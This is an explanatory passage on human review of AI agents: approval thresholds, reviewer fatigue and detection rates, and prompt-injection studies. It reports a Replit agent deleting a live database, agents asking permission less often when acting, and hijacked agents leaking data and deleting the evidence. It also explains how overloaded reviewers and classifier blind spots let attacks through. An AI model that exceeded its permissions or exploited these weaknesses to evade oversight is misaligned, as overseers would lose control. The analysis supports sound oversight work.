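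Wang and colleagues criticise how approval works now. A request to reorganise a program's login code can trigger dozens of prompts, turning users into what the researchers call "OK-button machines". Many products offer an "always allow" button, which reduces the prompts by permanently widening what the agent may do. Only two of the 21 products offer any way to narrow permissions again. In July 2025, an agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database. The researchers trace this to settings that gave the agent write access to real data during development work. They want automatic checks to handle routine actions so that people decide only the risky ones.

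### Reviewers at the model provider

Users or operators who misuse a model cannot be relied on to report themselves, so the company that runs the model has to look for misuse. When OpenAI released its Operator agent, it said it would use automated and human review to look for abuse, and would act against users who broke its rules. It also planned to use its investigators' findings to improve the automated detection.

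Investigators need to know which requests come from the same person, but an operator's customers may all reach the model through one account. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* therefore recommends that operators attach a *safety identifier* to each request, a code derived from the customer's username or email address that lets OpenAI recognise the customer without receiving the name. OpenAI can then trace misuse to one customer, with less risk of disrupting service for the others. The identifiers are optional, and an attacker who opens several accounts will have a different identifier for each.

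OpenAI doesn't state in either document how many conversations its staff read or how soon after an alert they read them. A delay matters most when a single answer can cause harm, because the user already has it, and less when a project takes weeks of questions. When users run an open-weight model themselves, no provider can review their conversations.

### Advice from industry and security agencies

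OpenAI gives developers the broadest advice, recommending that a person review outputs before use "wherever possible", especially in high-stakes fields and for computer code. The reviewer should know the system's limitations and have the material needed to check the output, such as the original notes behind a summary. A public chatbot could hardly operate if a person had to review every output, so in practice operators have to choose which ones to hold for review.

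OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* recommends that a person approve high-impact actions before the agent takes them. The approval step can be in the agent's tool or in the system that receives the request. For the email assistant, these are the tool that sends mail and the company's mail server. The mail server is the safer place if other software can also send mail, because every message has to pass through it.

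CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced joint guidance published on 1 May 2026 by six agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The Australian edition, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), warns that phishing emails could carry injections that make an email-monitoring agent download malware. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the agencies want human approval for actions "where the cost of error is high", such as system resets, deletion of critical records and network egress (traffic that leaves the network).

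Requiring human approval for outbound network requests would address most of the routes by which agents leak data. However, a reviewer would also have to approve every web page that a browsing agent opens, which could mean hundreds of approvals a day. The agencies' condition about the harm an error could cause would reduce that number, but an operator would then have to decide which requests are harmful enough to review, and CoSnitch's request looked like any other.

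The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated the advice on 24 July, asking organisations to keep human approval for high-impact or sensitive actions and to start with low-risk uses. On 11 August, it advised individuals to use agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive data, and to review and approve what the agents do.

None of this advice is binding in itself, though a contract or a regulator could make it so.

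### Legal duties in the European Union

Two EU laws bear on the recruiter's tool that scores CVs. The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, treats certain uses as high-risk, including employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. The European Commission's *Article 14* sets out the Act's rules on human oversight as of 27 July 2026. Whoever puts a high-risk system on the market must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The overseers must be able to understand its limits, interpret and override its output, stop the system, and stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

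Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each output. A recruiter could comply by having trained staff who monitor the tool and can overrule it, even if they leave most of its scores unchanged. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have each confirmed it, although EU or national lawmakers can waive this rule for police, border, migration and asylum work where they consider it disproportionate.

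The duties don't apply yet. Most were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them a few days before, partly because the technical standards that companies need were late. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, which include recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, which the National Law Review notes include medical devices. A system already on the market by the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

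Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision made solely by automated means if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that a contract requires, the law authorises or the person has explicitly agreed to. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still give their own view, contest the result and demand that a human intervene.

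A recruiter who lets the tool reject applicants by itself therefore already needs one of the exceptions. The recruiter may still need one even if a person clicks "confirm" on every rejection, because European data protection authorities require meaningful review by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that an automatic credit score can itself be a decision under Article 22 if lenders rely on it heavily.

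Neither law would require anyone to review the email assistant's messages. An ordinary email assistant isn't on the AI Act's list, and sending the payroll file to a stranger isn't a decision about a person under Article 22. The GDPR's general duty to keep personal data secure does apply, but the company chooses the safeguards.

None of these laws or guidelines sets a standard for how well reviewers must perform, such as a maximum miss rate. The two-person rule for biometric matches comes closest because it requires two competent reviewers, but both can still approve a wrong match. On automation bias, the AI Act requires only that overseers be able to stay aware of it. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, argue that this would be hard to enforce, and that the Act focuses on providers and neglects the design and working conditions that cause the bias. For example, an employer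 may give its recruiters 500 scores to check in one morning, and the company that sold the tool has little control over that.

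## Choosing which outputs a person reviews

A recruiter can't look closely at 500 scores in one morning. Software can pick out the outputs that most need a person's attention, but the rest take effect without review.

### A risk score and two thresholds

Usually, software gives each output or action a *risk score*, an estimate of how likely it is to be dangerous, and compares the score with two thresholds. The software allows anything that scores below the lower threshold, blocks anything above the upper one, and sends the rest to a person for review.

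The payment company Stripe scores payments from 0 to 100 for fraud risk, according to its *Supported attributes*. By default, a score of 65 or more counts as elevated risk and 75 or more as highest risk. The default rules in Stripe's *Fraud prevention rules* send elevated-risk payments to review and block the highest-risk ones, so a person reviews only payments that score from 65 to 74. Stripe now marks the blocking rule as deprecated and also offers controls with thresholds that adjust automatically.

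For AI agents, *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends a risk score based on the kind of action, the data or account it affects, any influence from untrusted text, the chain of people and agents who delegated the task, and departures from the agent's usual behaviour. If an agent tried to email the payroll file to a new address just after reading a stranger's message, the action would look risky on most of these factors. The score must not replace fixed rules. For example, a rule that personal data may never go to an outside address without explicit approval must hold even when the score is low.

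An agent may judge poorly when to ask the user, even when no attacker is steering it. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) gave ten models short scenarios, each with a proposed action, and had them choose whether to act, ask permission, request a missing fact or refuse. The models then carried out some of the same scenarios as tasks, with simulated tools. Every model asked the user less often when acting than when judging, and one model's rate fell from 47.5 to 4.2 per cent. The second test didn't show the models the proposed action, so some may have avoided the need to ask by choosing a different one.

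### When a review is worth its cost

The right thresholds depend on what each kind of mistake costs. Let *p* be the probability that an action is dangerous, *H* the harm if a dangerous action runs, *B* the cost of stopping a harmless one, and *c* the cost of a review. The reviewer wrongly approves a share *m* of dangerous actions and wrongly rejects a share *f* of harmless ones. The expected costs are:

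- Allow: *pH*
- Block: (1 − *p*)*B*
- Review: *c* + *pmH* + (1 − *p*)*fB*

Review is better than allowing the action when

*p*(1 − *m*)*H* > *c* + (1 − *p*)*fB*.

The left side is the expected harm that the review prevents. The right side is the cost of the reviewer's time plus the expected cost of stopping harmless work by mistake. Solving for *p* gives the lower threshold,

*p* = (*c* + *fB*) / ((1 − *m*)*H* + *fB*),

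and comparing review with blocking in the same way gives the upper one,

*p* = ((1 − *f*)*B* − *c*) / ((1 − *f*)*B* + *mH*).

Suppose that a leak through the email assistant costs the company £10,000, a wrongly blocked email costs £20 in extra work, and a review takes 30p worth of somebody's time. The thresholds then depend heavily on how good the reviewer is:

| Reviewer | Allow if *p* is below | Block if *p* is above |
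|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 0.003% | 98.5% |
| Wrong on 5% of dangerous and 5% of harmless actions | 0.014% | 3.6% |
| Wrong on 24% of dangerous and 14% of harmless actions | 0.041% | 0.70% |

When the harm is severe and reviewers make mistakes, software should block the riskiest actions and leave people to decide the moderately risky ones. A perfect reviewer should see almost everything, but a reviewer who misses one dangerous action in twenty should see nothing with more than a 3.6 per cent chance of being dangerous. This limit is so low because a leak is 500 times as harmful as a wrong block.

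The thresholds must also differ by type of action. If the worst outcome of a routine reply is a £100 mistake, the third reviewer's thresholds rise to about 4 and 41 per cent. The assistant should then send a reply that has a 1 per cent chance of being dangerous, but the software should block an email with the same chance of causing a £10,000 leak.

Doctors face the same choice when they can treat a patient, do nothing or order a test that is sometimes wrong. Pauker and Kassirer derived two thresholds for this choice in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). In *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (2023), de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues give formulas that match those above, with treatment in place of blocking and the test in place of review, when the test itself costs nothing. They add that a costly or harmful test may not be worth doing even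 when the probability of disease is between the thresholds.

Their review also gives a reason not to set thresholds by intuition alone. When no further test is available, calculations suggest treating for tuberculosis once its probability passes about 2 to 3 per cent, but most doctors say they wouldn't treat below 20 to 50 per cent, possibly because they find it worse to cause harm by treating than to allow it by not treating. An operator may be just as reluctant to block someone's work. The calculation can also be wrong, since it leaves out anything nobody has quantified, but a gap that large is worth investigating.

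The harm from a wrong decision can also change during the day. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* describes LookOut, an assistant for Microsoft's Outlook email program that estimated how likely the user was to want a meeting scheduled. It did nothing when the probability was low, asked the user when it was middling, and opened the calendar when it was high. An unwanted interruption is more disruptive when the user is concentrating on something else, so the threshold for acting should rise at those times.

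### The reject option and learning to defer

The theory behind this kind of routing is older than AI agents. In 1970, Chow analysed the best rule for a classifier that can decline to decide, an ability known as the *reject option*. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) writes the rule out for two classes. If a wrong answer costs 1 and declining costs *c*, which must be less than one half, the classifier should

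- answer "dangerous" if *p* > 1 − *c*,
- answer "harmless" if *p* < *c*,
- decline if *p* is between the two.

When *c* is 0.2, a person decides every case between 20 and 80 per cent. The earlier formulas give the same thresholds if the reviewer makes no mistakes and both kinds of error have a loss of 1. The software can follow the rule without an exact probability, because it treats an action at 88 per cent the same as one at 96 per cent.

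Researchers call this approach *selective classification*. They judge a system by its *coverage*, the share of cases it decides on its own, and by its error rate on those cases. Plotting error rate against coverage shows how much accuracy an operator gains by sending more cases to human reviewers.

Chow's rule depends only on the classifier's uncertainty, so it can send a person cases that the person will get wrong. *Learning to defer* also takes the person's likely accuracy into account. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, train two functions from examples of an expert's decisions, a classifier that answers and a rejector that chooses between the classifier and the expert. As Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, state the ideal rule, the system should defer when

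P(expert is correct | *x*) ≥ P(classifier's best answer is correct | *x*),

where *x* is the case to decide. Suppose an agent wants to run an encoded command, and the classifier is 60 per cent sure that the command is dangerous. A reviewer who can't decode it would be right half the time. With *c* at 0.2, Chow's rule would send the command to the reviewer, while learning to defer would leave the decision with the classifier.

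This basic version counts every error equally and sets no limit on the expert's workload. If one reviewer were better than the classifier and every colleague, that reviewer would get every case. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) adds unequal error costs and a maximum workload for each person. In fraud detection tests with nine simulated analysts, the method reduced the cost of errors by 8.4 per cent on average.

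Estimating a reviewer's accuracy requires knowing which of their past decisions were right. A bank usually learns that a payment was fraudulent because the customer complains. A company may never learn that a message its reviewer approved contained stolen data, so it has less data to train a system that estimates reviewers' accuracy.

### A day with 100,000 actions

Suppose a company's agents take 100,000 actions a day, and 10 of them are dangerous. The company uses a classifier with a false-alarm rate of 0.4 per cent and a miss rate of 17 per cent, the rates Anthropic measured for Claude Code's auto mode. The classifier flags about 400 of the 99,990 harmless actions and, on average, 8.3 of the 10 dangerous ones. Only about 2 per cent of the 408 flagged actions are dangerous. On average, 1.7 dangerous actions a day run without a flag.

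Suppose also that a reviewer takes 33 seconds per item, approves 24 per cent of dangerous actions and rejects 14 per cent of harmless ones. Volunteers had these results with the best of four approval screens tested in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026). With a conventional approval window, volunteers took only 16 seconds but approved 55 per cent of the dangerous actions. The table compares the company's options.

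| Policy | Review time per day | Dangerous actions that run | Harmless actions stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | None | 10 | 0 |
| Block every flagged action | None | 1.7 | 400 |
| Review every flagged action, 33 seconds each | 3.7 hours | 3.7 | 57 |
| Review all 100,000 actions, 16 seconds each | About 450 hours | 5.5 | About 8,300 |

Reviewing everything would take 57 people eight hours a day, and at that speed they would let through more dangerous actions than one person who spends half a day reviewing the flagged ones.

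Reviewing the flagged actions lets about 343 harmless ones go ahead that the software would otherwise have blocked. But the reviewer also releases about 2 of the 8 dangerous actions that the classifier had caught, so blocking every flagged action is safer. Even a perfect reviewer who checked only flagged actions could only match that safety, because the reviewer can release flagged actions but can't block any others.

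Review recovers work but lets more leaks through, so the better choice depends on what leaks and wrong blocks cost. If a leak costs £10,000 and a wrong block costs £20, blocking costs £8,000 a day in lost work, while review costs about £21,000, nearly all of it from the two extra leaks. Review becomes the better choice only if a wrong block costs more than about £60. A wrong block in Claude Code costs much less than that, since Anthropic reports that the agent usually finds another way after a single retry. When Claude Code runs without a user interface and reaches its limit on blocked actions, it ends the session because there is nobody to ask.

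To catch dangerous actions that the classifier misses, a person has to review some of the actions it didn't flag. Picking them at random achieves very little, because a random 1,000 would take nine hours to review and would include a dangerous one only about once every two months.

A more cautious classifier selects actions for review better. The first stage of Claude Code's check flags 8.5 per cent of harmless actions but misses only 6.6 per cent of dangerous ones. A company could block whatever both stages flag and have people review what only the first stage flags. The reviewers would get about 8,100 actions a day, one of them dangerous. The number of dangerous actions that run would fall from 1.7 to 0.9 a day, but reviewing would take 74 hours a day and wrongly stop about 1,150 harmless actions. If each wrong block again costs £20, this is worthwhile only if a dangerous action does more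 than about £32,000 of damage. The estimate is also uncertain because the difference between the two stages' miss rates comes from about five actions in Anthropic's sample of 52.

These rates come from different settings, so the results illustrate the trade-offs but don't predict what any company will see. Anthropic tested its classifier on a coding agent that its own employees used. The volunteers judged office tasks, and half of the requests they saw were unsafe. In this example, 2 per cent of flagged actions and one in 10,000 of all actions are unsafe. The daily totals of 100,000 actions and 10 unsafe ones are invented.

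### When more review makes a system less safe

The calculations so far use the same error rate for the reviewer's first item of the day and the 408th, but real performance varies more. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists in which the share of healthy mammograms correctly cleared fell from 83 per cent in the early morning to 72 per cent in the late morning. In a set of image labels made by online workers, Mou and colleagues also found nine workers who had passed the attention checks but whose accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points between the first and second halves of their sessions.

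If reviewers tire as they work, sending them one more item makes them less reliable on the next. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes a system that plans a whole session at once. It uses a curve in which accuracy rises as the reviewer warms up and then declines. The system from Mou and colleagues assumes no particular curve and adjusts to whether the reviewer's recent decisions were correct. Both teams tested their systems on simulated reviewers.

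Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, applied the idea to AI agents in June. The data were 125 coding-agent actions, chosen to be difficult, of which Turan had labelled 83 as needing approval or a block. Simple rules and a language model scored each action's risk, and every action above a threshold went to a simulated reviewer. The reviewer's reliability, meaning the chance of catching a dangerous action, was

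*r*(*ℓ*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *ℓ* − *C*)),

where *ℓ* is the number of reviews so far and *C* is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches everything up to the 25th review, 60 per cent of dangerous actions by the 45th, and 20 per cent from the 65th onwards.

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to review | Dangerous actions that run at that share | Dangerous actions that run if everything goes to review |
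|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

If the software sends the reviewer too few actions, dangerous ones run unchecked. If it sends too many, harmless actions use up the reviewer's capacity, and later dangerous ones get through. In this model, escalating every action is therefore less safe than escalating about two thirds of them.

In the formula, Turan assumed that fatigue makes reviewers' performance decline at a fixed rate after a fixed number of reviews. No data from real people support those numbers. Turan acknowledges this and calls for a study with human reviewers.

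The result also depends on a single reviewer taking actions in the order they arrive. Under the same formula, five reviewers with a capacity of 25 each could share all 125 actions and catch every dangerous one. A single reviewer could also start with the highest scores. Low-risk actions would then come last and couldn't reduce the attention given to earlier ones, so reviewing everything would never be less safe than reviewing some. Ordering by score only works for actions that can wait, such as a batch of letters to customers. The model is therefore better evidence for limiting each reviewer's workload than for reviewing fewer actions overall.

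If one person with a capacity of 50 reviewed all 408 flagged actions in the worked example, about 5.5 of the 8.3 dangerous ones would get through under Turan's fatigue formula, compared with 2 at the volunteers' error rate. A company could find out which estimate is closer for its own staff by adding harmless test items that look dangerous and recording how many reviewers catch at different times of day. Attackers can exploit an overloaded reviewer, so the workload limit matters for security as well as staff costs.

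### Disagreement over what counts as risky

All of these calculations depend on people agreeing about which actions are dangerous. Turan had a language model label the 125 actions three times, as a cautious reviewer, a pragmatic one and a strict rule-follower. Their agreement (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The pragmatic reviewer labelled 87 actions safe and the cautious one only 45. But Turan assigned the reviewers different attitudes, so some disagreement was built in, and the figure doesn't measure how much real reviewers would differ.

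People disagree too. In Pochampally's study, three computer science students labelled 156 scenarios, and all three chose the same response for only 79. On the simpler question of whether the agent should act or do anything else, their agreement was 0.54 on a similar scale. In *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing* (2026), three annotators used the same written criteria to decide where someone should have intervened in an agent's work. They flagged 8, 6 and 15 of the 56 actions, and no action was flagged by all three.

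Agreement can be much higher, however. *How Brittle is Agent Safety?* (2025) reports a kappa of 0.82 among trained experts who had clear guidelines for identifying harmful steps. They also had an easier question than whether an agent should stop and ask, because harm depends mostly on a step's effects. The decision to stop and ask depends on how much risk and interruption a person will accept. Training and guidelines can get reviewers to apply the same threshold, but someone still has to choose it.

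A model's judgment isn't enough to set these thresholds. When the user hadn't asked for the proposed action, the share of the students' votes in favour of acting fell from 81 to 53 per cent, but the models' rate of acting fell by 78 to 100 percentage points. A company that based its thresholds on the models' answers would stop many actions that about half of its users might accept.

The company can settle some cases in advance by writing down what counts as dangerous, such as any salary data sent to an outside address or any irreversible deletion. For the rest, it can have several people label the same sample of past actions and look at where they disagree. Unless it resolves those disagreements, whether an action goes ahead will depend on who is on duty.

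## How often reviewers catch dangerous outputs

People disagree about borderline actions, and the largest experiment on plainly dangerous commands found that people usually fail to recognise those too. Anthropic published the experiment in August 2026, when it announced that auto mode would become the default in Claude Code.

### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for a coding study. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and approved or rejected an agent's requests. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm, because only the text on the screen had changed. Anthropic then compared the testers' decisions with those of auto mode's classifier.

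The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6 per cent), while auto mode blocked 937 (89.0 per cent). Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers approved and allowed 6 that they blocked.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

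If a command ran only when both the tester and the classifier allowed it, the two together would stop 943 commands (137 + 800 + 6), or 89.6 per cent. Having the testers review every request would therefore raise detection from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent.

The testers caught 14.6 per cent of the commands that auto mode also blocked, but only 5.2 per cent of the ones it missed, where a second check would have been most useful. If their mistakes had been unrelated to auto mode's, they would have caught about 16 of those 116 missed commands instead of 6. Multiplying the two overall miss rates therefore makes the combination look safer than it is. Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands it used, so a few that were hard for both to recognise could explain the overlap in misses.

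The result is much worse if the classifier only flags commands and a person decides whether to release them. These testers would have stopped only the 137 commands (13.0 per cent) that both they and the classifier blocked. A real reviewer would know that the classifier had flagged the command and would probably be more careful. But even a reviewer who rejected half of the flagged commands would cut detection from 89 to about 44 per cent.

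Testers also blocked fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17 per cent early on to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests, while auto mode's rate stayed the same. The decline is consistent with approval fatigue, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the position of the dangerous command at random. If the testers who got through 50 requests were mostly the ones who clicked fastest, part of the decline would reflect differences between testers rather than fatigue.

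Fatigue can explain only a small part of the failure. Even at the start, the testers caught a smaller share of dangerous commands than the most exhausted reviewer in Turan's model, who catches 20 per cent. They would have caught more in shorter sessions, but would still have missed about five in six.

### How far the result carries over

Developers working on their own projects know what the agent is supposed to be doing and have something to lose. The testers had no project of their own at stake, and because the environment was artificial, they may have assumed that nothing in it could do any damage. But knowing that they were being evaluated may have made them more careful than usual.

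Anthropic also makes auto mode, the product that did better, and published the result to support making it the default. The article gives no false-alarm rate for either side in this experiment, which matters because a check that blocked everything would have scored 100 per cent. This is less of a concern for auto mode, which blocked only 0.4 per cent of harmless actions in Anthropic's earlier test on its employees' work.

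These weaknesses make the size of the gap uncertain, but auto mode probably still catches more dangerous commands than developers do. To match it, developers on their own projects would have to catch six and a half times as many as the testers did. The experiment used only obvious dangers, so the ranking could be different for subtle ones.

Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than asking people to approve every few steps, but notes that it would still have let 11 per cent of the commands through. Willison also wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results on prompt injection, and describes an attack that might get past any version of auto mode. In this attack, a malicious software package contains instructions for the agent to fetch some files with a particular tool before it runs the tests. The command looks routine, but the tool steals data. A person shown the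 same command would have no more information than the classifier.

### What approval rates can and can't show

Claude Code's users approve 97 per cent of its permission requests, according to the August article. Anthropic put the figure at 93 per cent in March. The company thinks the high rate suggests that many users click without reading. The rate alone isn't enough to show this, because most requests are harmless and a careful user should approve them.

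Suppose 10 of 10,000 requests are dangerous. One user reads every request and rejects nine of the dangerous ones, along with 291 harmless ones they would rather handle differently. Another user rejects 300 requests at random, which stops an average of 0.3 dangerous ones. Both users have the same approval rate, 97 per cent, though the first catches far more dangerous requests. Measuring that difference requires knowing which requests were dangerous, so the experiment with planted commands is better evidence than approval rates.

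Users are much more critical of plans. When Claude proposes a plan for a task and asks for approval, they reject it 39 per cent of the time. A plan covers many steps in one decision, and users often have their own opinion about how to do the job. This rejection rate suggests that people read plans, but most of the rejected plans were probably just not what the user wanted, so the rate is little evidence of whether users would find an attack in one.

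Many agent actions run without human review. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission requests, and 62 per cent of users have either used that mode or told the software to stop asking about system commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) links this to harm. It examined 290 reports about agents and files, and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the agent's actions were approved automatically, and in 31 the request showed a command but not its effect on the files, with some reports having both problems.

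### The comparison of flagged sessions

From May to June 2026, Anthropic also collected sessions of real use that its safety system had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. A model graded each session on how much harm the agent did and how explicitly the user had asked for it. A score of 7 out of 10 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live database.

Among flagged sessions, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode contained harm of at least that severity that the user hadn't explicitly requested. Anthropic found a higher rate with manual approval at every severity level it tested.

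This evidence is weaker than the experiment's because nobody assigned users to a mode at random. People who follow Anthropic's advice to review high-stakes changes themselves do some of their riskiest work under manual approval. Manual sessions could therefore contain more serious harm even if people reviewed as well as the classifier did.

The percentages also don't show how many sessions were flagged in each mode. Suppose the safety system flagged 1,000 of 100,000 manual sessions and 4,000 of 100,000 auto mode sessions. Serious harm would then have occurred in 63 manual sessions and 96 auto mode sessions, so auto mode would be more dangerous. These totals are invented, but Anthropic doesn't publish the real ones, so the comparison can't rule this out.

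Anthropic's advice to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure is still reasonable. The experiment tested routine approvals on a project the testers didn't own. Someone who makes one such change a week, knows exactly what it should do and would have to repair any damage may be far more attentive, but the experiment didn't measure how well such a person would do. They would still be better off keeping the automatic check, because a user who switches auto mode off to review a change personally has to catch everything the classifier would have caught.

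### Users rarely notice a compromised agent

Claude Code's testers could see the dangerous command, but an injected instruction can also change an agent's answer while leaving it looking ordinary. For example, a hidden line in one CV can change a ranking of job applicants.

In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) built nine tasks in which the agent had been compromised and gave three to each of 303 people. Participants had a job to finish, such as choosing a candidate or answering email, and the instructions didn't mention attacks. Some saw one general notice about risks at the start, others saw a reminder beside every answer, and the rest got an alert that interrupted them when the agent's output looked suspicious. Afterwards, the researchers used a questionnaire to ask participants whether they had noticed anything unusual.

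| Warning | Noticed anything unusual |
|---|---|
| One notice at the start | 8.6% |
| Reminder beside every answer | 20.0% |
| Interrupting alert | 25.0% |

Even an answer of "unsure" counted as noticing. Far fewer people could describe what had gone wrong, 2.7 per cent with the notice and 17.2 per cent with the alert. In the email task, a hostile message made the agent send private information in a reply and then delete the evidence. The share of people who noticed something rose only from 9.3 per cent with the notice to 15 per cent with the alert. For a badly written cover letter, which is much easier to check, the share rose from 6.3 to 40 per cent.

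The alert clearly did better than the notice, but the exact rates are uncertain because the paper gives one set of group sizes when it describes the design and another with the results. Every agent in the study was compromised, so the study doesn't show how many people would have reported something odd about an agent that was working properly. Participants also were not asked to approve or reject the harmful actions, so the study didn't measure how often people who noticed a problem would have blocked it.

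Knowing that a task was risky didn't help participants much. They rated errors in a medical report as the most serious, at 4.33 out of 5, yet noticed only 7.3 per cent of the attacks there. Some who missed an attack said the warnings made them trust the system more, because they took the warnings as a sign that somebody was looking after their safety. With the notice, technical professionals had a slightly lower detection rate than other users, at 6.8 against 9.6 per cent. Li and colleagues treat this as a paradox of expertise, but in groups of 69 and 114 people the difference could easily be due to chance.

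### Checking without finding the fault

People might do better if they had to accept or reject the work and had time to test it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six short programming tasks and a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two of the tasks. In two others it had a defect that made the supplied tests fail, and in the remaining two it had a defect that the tests didn't catch. The instructions explained that passing the tests didn't guarantee correct code.

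Participants fixed 28 (39 per cent) of the 71 hidden defects with a usable result. They were almost as confident when they failed to fix a defect as when they succeeded. In 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect remained, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Most of them had checked something. The researchers traced how far each check got:

| Stage | Tasks out of 71 |
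|---|---|
| Did any check beyond the supplied tests | 65 |
| Checked something specific to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two defects without going through all these stages.

The largest loss came between the first two stages. In 23 tasks, participants only made general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. One program was supposed to subtract refunds from a bill but ignored them. Rerunning the example might not reveal this, but a test with a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. In five tasks, participants produced evidence of the defect but didn't realise what it meant.

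The share of hidden defects that participants fixed rose with skill, from 17 per cent for beginners to 39 per cent for intermediate programmers and 57 per cent for advanced ones, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Participants spent almost twice as long on tasks where they found the defect (10.8 minutes against 5.8), but some of that time went on fixing it, so the figures don't establish that slowing down would have helped.

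The detection rate rose from 28 per cent in the first three tasks to 51 per cent in the last three, after participants had seen their first results. Their checks were better targeted in the second half, though no more frequent. Practice may explain some of the improvement. Detection also varied from 8 to 75 per cent between tasks, so the overall rate depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose.

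These were short exercises with ordinary defects and no attacker. But an attacker trying to get harmful code past a reviewer would aim for the same kind of defect, one that passes the tests and looks finished.

### Automation bias

Automation bias, or relying too much on a machine, includes overlooking a problem because the machine gave no warning. Passing tests seem to have had this effect on people in the coding study. One participant said that when both sets of checks passed, "I assumed the solution was correct."

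People tend to stop checking a reliable system because checking takes effort and rarely finds a problem. Dissanayake and colleagues cite decades of research in which people monitored automation less when it was reliable. One of the 12 regular AI users they interviewed described examining the system's work at first, then leaving it alone once it was doing well. An attacker benefits from an assistant's good record, because reviewers are less likely to scrutinize a hijacked request that comes from it.

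A visible failure may restore reviewers' attention, but perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after a task with failing tests, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so the result is only a reason to run a larger study.

### Rare dangers are easier to miss

People also miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe measured this effect in breast cancer screening (*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, 2013). Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening work, slowly enough that cancer remained rare in the radiologists' daily reading. The radiologists missed 30 per cent of the cancers. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a single session, where half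 the cases had cancer, and missed 12 per cent.

The images were identical, so harder cases can't explain the difference. The setting changed along with the frequency, since the later session had no effect on patients, but that would probably make readers less careful.

Part of the explanation is that the same evidence means less when danger is rare. Suppose a suspicious detail appears in 80 per cent of dangerous requests and 5 per cent of harmless ones. If half of all requests are dangerous, a request with that detail is dangerous 94 per cent of the time. If one request in 300 is dangerous, the figure is

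0.8 / (0.8 + 299 × 0.05) ≈ 5 per cent.

A reviewer who has learned from experience to let suspicious details pass will be right 19 times out of 20 but will still approve most of the dangerous requests. This is a sensible way to avoid false alarms, but it is a bad policy when a single miss could do far more harm than many wrong rejections.

Experiments with many dangerous items therefore tend to overstate how often reviewers catch them. Hossain and colleagues tested approval screens with requests that were half malicious, and they warn that real deployments will differ. Sending reviewers only the items a classifier flags should help, because dangerous items are more common among those. In the earlier example of a company's agents, this raised the share of dangerous actions under review from one in 10,000 to about one in 50.

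### Where people did better

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had people without a software background supervise an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and purchases. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or announcing publicly that the user was travelling. The 34 people who had to approve every action blocked 59.6 per cent of the overreaching actions and allowed 94.1 per cent of the necessary ones.

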